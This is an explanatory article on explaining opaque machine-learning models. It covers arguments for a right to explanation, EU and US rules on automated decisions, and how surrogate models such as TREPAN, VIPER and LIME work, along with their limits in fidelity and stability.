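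Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical systems is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system works on new patients or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. On this view, people should ask of each system whether its opacity causes either of these difficulties.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite all these difficulties, then outcomes are no reason to prefer a more explainable but less accurate process. The system tested in MASAI looks like such a case. Trials can therefore mostly settle the disagreement about outcomes, one system at a time. But very few systems have been through a trial like MASAI, and an accuracy score can't replace one.

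### Whether people have a claim to reasons

Other arguments for explanation would hold even if opaque systems gave the best outcomes. Kyle Behm was qualified for the low-skilled service jobs he applied for in 2012 and 2013, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality tests that came with the applications. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint.

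Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and that a bare fact such as a red score does not show a non-expert that anything is wrong. People need to know what the rules are and why the decision-maker thinks them appropriate before they can have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy, and argues that they matter most in institutions that people can't avoid and that hold power over them, such as courts, employers and lenders.

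Vredenburgh says explanation is a right only if it protects an important interest that is under threat, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden of providing it is tolerable. The last condition is the hardest to meet for deep networks, because an explanation simple enough to use may leave out what matters, while a detailed one tailored to each person would be very expensive.

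Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and leaving out the details of the calculation. An organisation may keep using its complex network to make decisions and explain them with a simpler model that has explicit rules, after testing whether the two models' outputs match on new cases. The simpler model is a global surrogate, and the test measures its fidelity. Explaining the rules works well for some systems. An Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work because it treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year, and anyone who learned that rule could see what was wrong with it.

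That program followed a simple formula, though, and a rule drawn from a surrogate may not be the one the network follows. If a tree matches a network in 95 of 100 cases, the other five people receive rules under which the decision should have gone the other way. They may well be the people with the most reason to complain. Even if the tree matched the network in every case, it could use the wrong feature, as in the earlier loan example, and an applicant who acted on it would gain nothing. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, so the proposal needs faithfulness as well as fidelity.

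Other philosophers reach similar conclusions from different values. According to Buijsman, Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan says that doctors who respect a patient's dignity and autonomy must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, because doctor and patient decide together. Lazar is concerned with democratic legitimacy. AI systems give some people power over others, and Lazar argues that this power, even when used for the common good, is legitimate only if those who live under it can understand and challenge it.

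Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to a patient's autonomy often comes from a system offering only one treatment, rather than from its opacity. A system that ranked several treatments would leave the choice to the patient, however opaque it was. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, goes further and denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions.

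None of these arguments establishes how much accuracy we should give up to get reasons, and the answer probably varies with the decision. The claim to reasons seems strongest for loans, jobs and welfare payments, where an institution applies its own rules and people could have met or disputed them. It seems weaker for a mammogram, because whether a woman has a tumour doesn't depend on anybody's rules, and most women would presumably care more about having a tumour found than about having the result explained.

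### Giving the network a different role

Buijsman's own proposal is that people should be able to explain the final decision, which need not mean explaining the system that helped with it. He advises against systems whose output has the same content as the decision, because they reduce the person to checking. He gives three examples of better roles:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which hypotheses to consider and which tests to run. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results that they understand.
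- In another Swedish study of breast screening, a network replaced one of the two radiologists and read the mammograms independently of the other. If either raised an alarm, the woman went for further tests.
- A health insurer lets a system approve claims that score high enough. Employees judge all the others without its help, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons.

A network that reads scans independently of a radiologist can catch cancers the radiologist misses. Suppose the radiologist finds 70% of cancers, the network finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Following up every alarm from either one would find 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94% of cancers. It would also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, nearly 6% of healthy women would have needless tests. In practice, the two would often miss the same cancers, so the gain would be smaller.

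The proposal is less attractive where a network clearly outperforms people, because a final decision made independently of the network is only as accurate as the person making it. The insurer avoids this loss of accuracy because a mistaken approval costs only money and nobody will contest it. Few medical decisions are like that. In the warfarin case, either a wrong yes or a wrong no could kill the patient.

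MASAI doesn't quite fit the proposal either. The network sorted mammograms for single or double reading, which is the kind of role Buijsman favours, but it also marked suspicious areas before the radiologist decided, so their judgements were not independent. The good results suggest that the two judgements don't always need to be strictly separate.

### What the law requires

Lenders and hospitals have to decide whether proven accuracy is enough to use a network that nobody can explain, even if philosophers can leave the question open. European and American laws mostly allow opaque networks but require whoever uses one to provide certain explanations.

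Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Whether this amounts to a right to an explanation was long disputed. Babic and Cohen (2024) noted that many scholars thought it did, while *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* called it a matter of some legal controversy.

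The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the point in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not have understood it. Telling her how much different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

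The ruling therefore leaves room for a local post-hoc explanation of an opaque network. But the words "actually applied" seem to require that the explanation be faithful, so a surrogate that matched the decisions but named the wrong features would probably not be enough. Leaving the final decision to a lender doesn't necessarily avoid the rule either. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

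Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make systems classed as high-risk transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to be able to follow the network's whole calculation.

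Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's view that it is the decision that needs explaining. The right covers listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Breast screening is not on the list, so a woman in a programme like MASAI could not rely on Article 86.

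Most of these rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use to anyone before the end of 2027.

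American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a network made the decision. This qualifies Amodei's remark that the law keeps such models out of mortgage lending, since a lender may use a network if it can state accurate reasons.

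The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to choose the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. This suits a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor. A network with interactions between factors doesn't assign points to each one, so a lender needs a method such as Shapley values to divide the score among them. Different definitions of importance can produce different reasons.

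In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a complex model if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as it reduced its role. But circulars only interpret the law, and lenders must give applicants reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B whether or not these two circulars still stand.

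Bank supervisors have to decide which explanations to accept from banks. *Managing explanations* (2025) was published by the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises supervisors worldwide. The paper treats Shapley values and local surrogates as useful but limited, because their results can be inaccurate or unstable and an explanation of one case may not apply to others. It still suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided that the bank assesses the risks and manages them with other safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the use of complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model's output.

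## How can a small model stand in for a whole network?

Building a global surrogate, the kind of model Vredenburgh's proposal relies on, takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the records of past loan applicants. The true outcomes are not needed.
2. Run the network on these inputs and record its outputs.
3. Train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the recorded outputs.
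4. Run both models on fresh inputs and measure the fidelity.
5. Read the surrogate as an approximate description of how the network's output depends on its input.

Only the third step differs much from ordinary training. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, trains a tree at most three questions deep on a network's predicted labels in a few lines of code. Because the tree learns from these predictions instead of the true labels, it describes the network rather than the task. If the network wrongly refuses everyone from one district, a good surrogate does the same, and a reader can find the rule responsible.

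For numerical outputs, where exact agreement is rare, *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) measures fidelity by the average squared difference

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the surrogate and a lower value is better. The test inputs should come from the population the explanation is meant for, because a surrogate that matches a network on one hospital's patients may not match it on another's.

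A surrogate describes only how the network behaves. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), an introductory guide to the field, notes that such a model can reveal relations between features and outputs but gives no deep insight into how the network represents data internally.

### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented a program called TREPAN that builds a decision tree from a network. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree-building, which divides the training cases at every question and soon runs short of them. One of their datasets had 303 heart patients. After three even splits, fewer than 40 patients would remain at each branch, which is too few to choose the next question reliably. A network can label any case, including an invented one, so TREPAN can get as many labelled cases as it needs:

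1. The network labels all the training cases. The tree starts as a single leaf, which is an end point that gives one answer.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where another question could raise fidelity most. Its score for a leaf is the share of all cases that arrive there, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 30% of cases and disagrees with the network on 20% of them scores 0.06.
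3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases for that leaf. If too few training cases reach the leaf, it invents more by drawing a random value for each feature, roughly as often as that value occurs in the training data. Every invented case must fit the answers that lead to the leaf. If the path is "over 60" and "has chest pain", all the invented patients are over 60 and have chest pain. The network then labels them.
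4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers, and tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be a question such as "are at least two of these three symptoms present?"
5. It stops dividing a branch once the network almost certainly gives nearly all cases there the same answer. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so an invented patient may have a combination of values that no real patient has. The tree could then use some of its 15 questions to describe how the network behaves in cases that never occur.

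On the heart data, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases. The trees averaged about 12 questions and classified 81.8% of cases correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 74.6% for the better of two programs that trained trees on the true labels. The networks were tiny by current standards, with one middle layer of at most 40 units, but the same procedure works for a model of any size because TREPAN doesn't use a network's internal structure.

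### Distilling a digit classifier

Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is also known as distillation. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied it to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary tree asks about one feature at a time, and a single pixel reveals little about a digit. Each question in their soft tree instead takes a weighted sum of all the pixels and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

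$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x w_i + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ are the weights of question $i$, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf has fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. In a tree of depth eight, the explanation of one prediction is a list of eight questions. A person can view the weights of each question as a picture. In a smaller tree, one such picture shows that the question separates threes from eights by the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

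Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities. The label for an image might be "3", while the network gives 80% to 3 and 15% to 8. These probabilities add the information that this 3 looks rather like an 8.

The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. The best tree trained on labels alone reached 94.45%, and the distilled tree reached 96.76%. Distillation closed about half of the gap, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. Distillation closed much less of the gap on a dataset of capital letters described by simple numerical measurements, where the tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0% and the group of networks it was distilled from reached 95.9%.

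Frosst and Hinton measured accuracy and did not report fidelity, because they meant the tree to replace the network. The tree's path then explains each decision exactly, but the tree is less accurate than the network.

### A tree that a computer can check

A network that plays a game or controls a robot follows a policy, which selects an action in each situation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that turns such a policy into a decision tree so that a computer can prove things about the tree.

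Copying a player is harder than copying a classifier. A tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the network would never have reached, so recordings of the network's games don't show what to do there. VIPER therefore trains a tree on the network's games and then lets the tree play. It records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. For the video game Pong, it repeated this for 80 rounds of ten games each and kept the best tree.

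This loop comes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER's addition is to sample each situation $s$ in proportion to what is at stake there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the network's expected total reward from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if it first takes action $a$ and then plays as usual. While the ball is far away, even the worst move barely reduces this total, so the weight is close to zero. The weight is larger when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because a wrong move then loses a point.

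Plain fidelity does not capture this difference, and Bastani and colleagues use an example to show how badly it can mislead. A player walks along a corridor with the largest reward behind a door just before the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The network walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left matches the network at every step except the one at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs from the network almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

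In Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes (questions and leaves) and won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Both trees were given the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, so they did not have to interpret the screen image as the network did.

The formal check used a simplified Pong in which one paddle plays against a wall. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. A few linear inequalities define the situations each leaf covers, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. The researchers could therefore write "the paddle misses the ball" as a combination of linear inequalities and use a standard solver to search for a starting position that satisfies it. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree,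 the solver proved that no losing start remained. Each check took about five seconds.

The proof applies only to the tree, so the guarantee holds only for someone who uses the tree in place of the network. It also assumes that the equations describe the game correctly. The original network did not fail from that starting position, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others. For the real Pong, they had no equations, so they could check only how much a situation can change before the tree's move changes.

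### Surrogates made of curves

Decision trees are awkward for showing a gradual effect, such as a risk that climbs with age, and the curves of an additive model show it better. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive surrogates to networks trained on five datasets, including the pneumonia records discussed earlier.

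They first tested whether the curves describe the network or merely the data. They trained a large and a small network on the same artificial data, whose true curves they knew. The large network was accurate, and its surrogate closely matched the true curves. The small network's error was more than three times as large, and its surrogate showed only their rough shape. Since the data were the same, the difference must reflect what each network had learned.

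The curves also revealed a possible fault in a credit-scoring network. The scores from lenders' models are expected to move in a set direction as certain features increase, and the network's curves did so for 15 of 16 such features. But the curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then tested the network directly by changing only this feature, and the score rose with it for 70% of applicants. This is a good way to use a surrogate, because the final evidence did not depend on how closely the surrogate matched the network.

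Additive surrogates do worst where features interact. In bicycle rental data, demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday at weekends. A single curve for the time of day has to average the two patterns. The network's typical error in predicting rentals was 0.38, and the additive surrogate's was 0.98. Adding terms for pairs of features cut the surrogate's error to 0.60, but each pair adds a surface that someone has to read, and 12 features form 66 pairs.

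### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Suppose a network answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and a tree agrees with it on 920. The tree's fidelity is 92%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 98%. On each of the 80 questions where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The tree therefore has 900 − 80 = 820 correct answers if the network is right on all 80, and 900 + 80 = 980 if the tree is.

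Suppose that a simple rule trained on the true answers gets 850 questions right. The network gets 50 more right than the rule, but the tree disagrees with the network on 80 questions, so the tree could do no better than the rule. This is quite likely if most of the questions are easy. If the tree and the network give the same answers to 800 easy questions, they agree on only 120 of the other 200, or 60%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. For a network that outperforms people, the hard questions may be the ones people most want explained. A more useful measure would be fidelity on only the cases where the network's answer differs from that of a simple rule or a human expert.

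*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found such a loss using linear surrogates. The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in a set of numbers that a model reproduces, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 when compared with the network's predictions. Compared with the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear regression trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

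A linear surrogate was bound to score lower than the network, because the network's lead came from non-linear patterns, which a linear model can't represent. The regression was already about the best linear model of the costs, so no linear surrogate could score much above 0.78, however well it copied the network. The further drop to 0.67 is odd, because it would mean that the network had missed linear patterns worth 0.11 that an ordinary regression captures, although the network missed only 0.13 in total. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for this result, and the extra drop may come from how the models were fitted.

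Eshbaugh's other tests show when fidelity is a useful warning and when it isn't. On artificial data that followed a wavy curve, the network scored 0.98, while the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity were both about zero, so the low fidelity was a clear reason to distrust the surrogate. On Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's predictions were clearly worse than the network's in that range but better in the top 10%, because the network's error nearly doubled there. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it didn't reflect this change.

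Surrogate trees have often kept part of a network's advantage. The table compares each surrogate with the best similar model that the same researchers trained on true labels alone. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows what share of the network's lead over that model the surrogate kept.

| Task | Source | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | Tree trained on labels | Surrogate tree | Lead kept |
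|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Craven and Shavlik | 94.1% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | Craven and Shavlik | 85.7% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 52% |
| Protein-coding DNA | Craven and Shavlik | 92.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 16% |
| Votes in Congress | Craven and Shavlik | 95.9% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 53% |
| Handwritten digits | Frosst and Hinton | Not reported | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | 49% |
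| Capital letters | Frosst and Hinton | Not reported | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 17% |

Fidelity does not reliably predict the values in the last column. The protein-coding trees had higher fidelity than the promoter trees but kept far less of the network's lead.

The amount of training data may explain some of the difference. A tree trained on a few hundred labeled cases has too few to learn from, and a network can supply more. The heart data had 303 cases and the protein-coding data had 20,000, so the protein-coding trees had less to gain from extra labels. A linear regression has so few numbers to learn that it rarely needs more cases. But four small datasets from the 1990s can't establish this, and the type of task surely matters too.

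### When a tree becomes too large to read

A larger tree can usually match a network more closely, but each improvement tends to require adding more nodes than the last. In Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes tied with the opponent, one with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, and reaching 21 took 769 nodes.

Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used a much better network for the same kind of robot, which scored 8,898. Its tree, limited to a size of 1,024, scored 5,023. Either the smaller tree or the more skilful network could explain the larger loss. With the same limit, trees nearly matched the networks on easier tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

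Whether a tree is readable depends on what a person wants to learn from it. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, but if it is well balanced, the path to each leaf is only about nine questions long. A person can therefore follow one decision without understanding how the tree behaves overall. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER on similar grounds. A computer can always list the rules behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree.

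The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) are larger still, with about 1,800 questions for each agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. The paper summarises them by how often each feature appears. The distance to the nearest target, for example, accounts for 18% of the questions. A person learns much less from this measure of feature importance than from reading a small tree. Large trees can still be useful for automatic checks, which don't require anyone to read them.

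The number of questions in a tree can also be a misleading guide to how readable it is. TREPAN's protein-coding trees averaged only 10 questions, but these contained 36 conditions. Frosst and Hinton's tree of depth eight has up to 255 questions, each of which assigns a weight to every pixel. Craven and Shavlik counted questions and conditions because they found comprehensibility hard to measure, and there is still no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable.

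Better methods can make a model of a given size more faithful to the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared full trees of 3 to 31 questions with lopsided trees that grow step by step. With enough questions, the lopsided trees came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size.

Standard tree programs choose one question at a time and don't revise earlier choices, so they can miss a better tree of the same size. Newer solvers search for the best possible tree, or the best rule list, which is a chain of "if this, then that, otherwise" statements. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in their survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that these solvers could build surrogates if researchers gave them a network's outputs in place of true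 labels. A completed search would also show whether low fidelity comes from the limits on the tree's size and type or from a poor choice of questions. If the best tree with 15 questions matches the network on only 80% of the recorded cases, the reader has to accept a larger tree or a rougher description. But the search becomes very slow for large problems, and a tree that is optimal on the recorded cases may still do badly on new ones.

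Some surrogates are exact. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that turns a set of boosted trees into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. The original model must be made of trees, so the method does not apply to deep networks. For networks, *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure to find a tree faster than the best known methods that only query the network.

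A surrogate can also stay small by covering only some of the inputs. In the hybrid models that Vidal and Ferry describe, a short rule list decides the cases it fits and passes the rest to the network. The share of cases that the rules decide measures the system's transparency. Because the rules actually make the decisions in those cases, their fidelity to the network doesn't matter. But the network probably still decides many of the cases where it does better than simple rules, and those decisions need another kind of explanation.

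## How can a simple model explain a single prediction?

Even when no small tree can copy a whole network, the network may behave simply around a single case, and local surrogates rely on this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for building them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is model-agnostic in that, like TREPAN, it uses only a model's outputs.

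### How LIME works

LIME explains one prediction in six steps:

1. Divide the case into features that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image.
2. Make a large number of variants of the case, often thousands, by masking random selections of features. A masked word disappears, and a masked patch turns grey.
3. Run the network on every variant and record its output, such as the probability it gives to "electric guitar".
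4. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original.
5. Pick the few features that best predict the recorded outputs, and fit a linear regression to them in which variants with larger weights count for more.
6. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the feature raises the output in this neighbourhood.

For tables of numbers, such as blood values, LIME changes the values at random instead of masking them.

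In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad g(z')=w\cdot z',\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original case and $z$ is a variant. The list $z'$ marks each of the variant's features as on (1) or off (0). The network's output is $f(z)$ and the surrogate's is $g(z')$. The variant's weight, $\pi_x(z)$, depends on its distance $D(x,z)$ from the original and on the neighbourhood width $\sigma$. With a small $\sigma$, only variants very similar to the original count. At most $K$ coefficients may differ from zero, so that a person can read them all. Trying every set of $K$ features would take too long, so LIME first selects $K$ features with the lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. With a different formula for the weights, much the same regression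 gives Shapley values.

In one example, Google's Inception network labeled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with 32% probability and "acoustic guitar" with 24%. The patches with positive coefficients for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looks understandable. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

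Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. So that they would know the correct answers, they trained small decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words to judge any product review. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words on average. This tests faithfulness directly, but the models were far simpler than a deep network, for which no such list of correct answers exists.

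### The phrase "not good"

A two-word phrase has only four variants, so a person can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a sentiment network scores text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and gives the scores in the middle column. The last column shows the linear model that best fits these scores if all four variants have equal weight.

| Words left in | Network's score | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|
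| None | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is a difference between two averages. The network's average score is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 with "not" and (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 without it, so the coefficient for "not" is −0.45. For "good", the averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the coefficient is 0.05. The model also has an intercept, a constant that gives its score when both words are masked:

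$$g = 0.675 - 0.45\,\text{not} + 0.05\,\text{good}$$

Each of the four scores is off by 0.175, so the squared errors add up to 0.1225. The squared differences between the network's scores and their average add up to 0.3275, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.1225/0.3275, or about 0.63.

A reader of these coefficients would conclude that "good" hardly matters. In fact it raises the score by 0.4 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 after "not". The coefficient of 0.05 is the average of these two effects and describes neither. The linear model has no way to represent that "not" reverses "good", because this is an interaction. An extra term for the two words together would make the fit exact:

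$$g = 0.5 - 0.1\,\text{not} + 0.4\,\text{good} - 0.7\,(\text{not}\times\text{good})$$

As with the additive surrogates, though, the pairs soon become too many to read: a review of 50 words has 1,225.

The $R^2$ of 0.63 shows that the explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't show what is missing. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a network may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even close to the case being explained. They also pointed out that the choice of features can hide the reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

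### Wolves, huskies and snow

LIME is most useful when a model relies on something a person can see is irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

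To test whether people notice such faults, the team built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier, a logistic regression that took its inputs from an early layer of Inception, learned to label an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, including two mistakes: a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who said it might be using snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

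No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the students having longer to think. The extra time probably doesn't account for all of it, since almost everyone found the right answer the second time. The fault was easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted the snow, but a network that outperforms people may rely on patterns whose relevance they can't judge at a glance.

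### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws its variants at random, so a second run on the same case fits the regression to different data, as *Green LIME* (2025) explains. If two features matter about equally, which one appears on the short list can depend on chance. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, produces the same list every time, but a different seed could still produce a different list.

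Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using a small network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours. LIME treats each measurement at each hour as a separate feature, for a total of 600. The team ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients, with 1,000 variants of the patient's data per run. Pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other.

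The lists of the top five features also differed. The team measured their overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The averages were 0.26 and 0.18. Two lists of five that share two features have an overlap of 0.25, so a doctor who ran LIME twice would typically see at least three of the five reasons change.

Using more variants makes the explanations more consistent. S-LIME, the team's modified version of LIME, keeps adding variants until a statistical test indicates that a new run would probably choose the same features. With up to 100,000 variants, the overlap of the top five features rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second. Running a deep network on so many variants takes a lot of computation. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the network takes up most of LIME's time, and that using fewer variants to save time makes repeated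 explanations less consistent.

LIME's explanations are more stable on some tasks than on others. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, its explanations of detected faults hardly changed between runs. There was more variation in its explanations of a neural network's energy predictions for buildings close to the boundary between two building types.

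Consistency doesn't make an explanation correct, either. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network like theirs, in which case S-LIME would give the same poor explanation every time.

### Why the neighbourhood width changes the answer

The "not good" example used equal weights. LIME normally gives less weight to variants with more masked words, which can even change the sign of a coefficient. In the table below, a variant with $m$ masked words has weight $\exp(-m/\sigma^2)$, and $R^2$ uses the same weights.

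| Width $\sigma$ | Weight with one word masked | Coefficient for "not" | Coefficient for "good" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.61 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.79 | −0.29 | 0.99 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, "good" has a negative coefficient because removing it from "not good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4. With equal weights, the coefficient is slightly positive, because "good" raises the score slightly more when "not" is absent than it lowers it when "not" is present. Each coefficient correctly summarises its own neighbourhood, so readers need to know the width to interpret it. The $R^2$ of 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because at the narrow width the variant with both words masked hardly counts, and a linear model with three adjustable numbers can always match the other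 three scores.

Narrow neighbourhoods make the instability worse when there are many features. The usual width for images is 0.25. Suppose LIME divides an image into 20 patches and masks each with probability one half. A variant with one masked patch has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a variant with ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one variant in 50,000 has fewer than two masked patches, so a run of 2,000 will probably contain none. LIME's standard image software also applies a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero. With so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates the fit, and the ranking of the patches becomes largely random.

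*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured this on ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, by explaining its predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At the usual width, even with more than 2,000 variants, the top 20 patches from different seeds had an overlap of about 0.4, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 patches. The surrogate's $R^2$ was close to zero.

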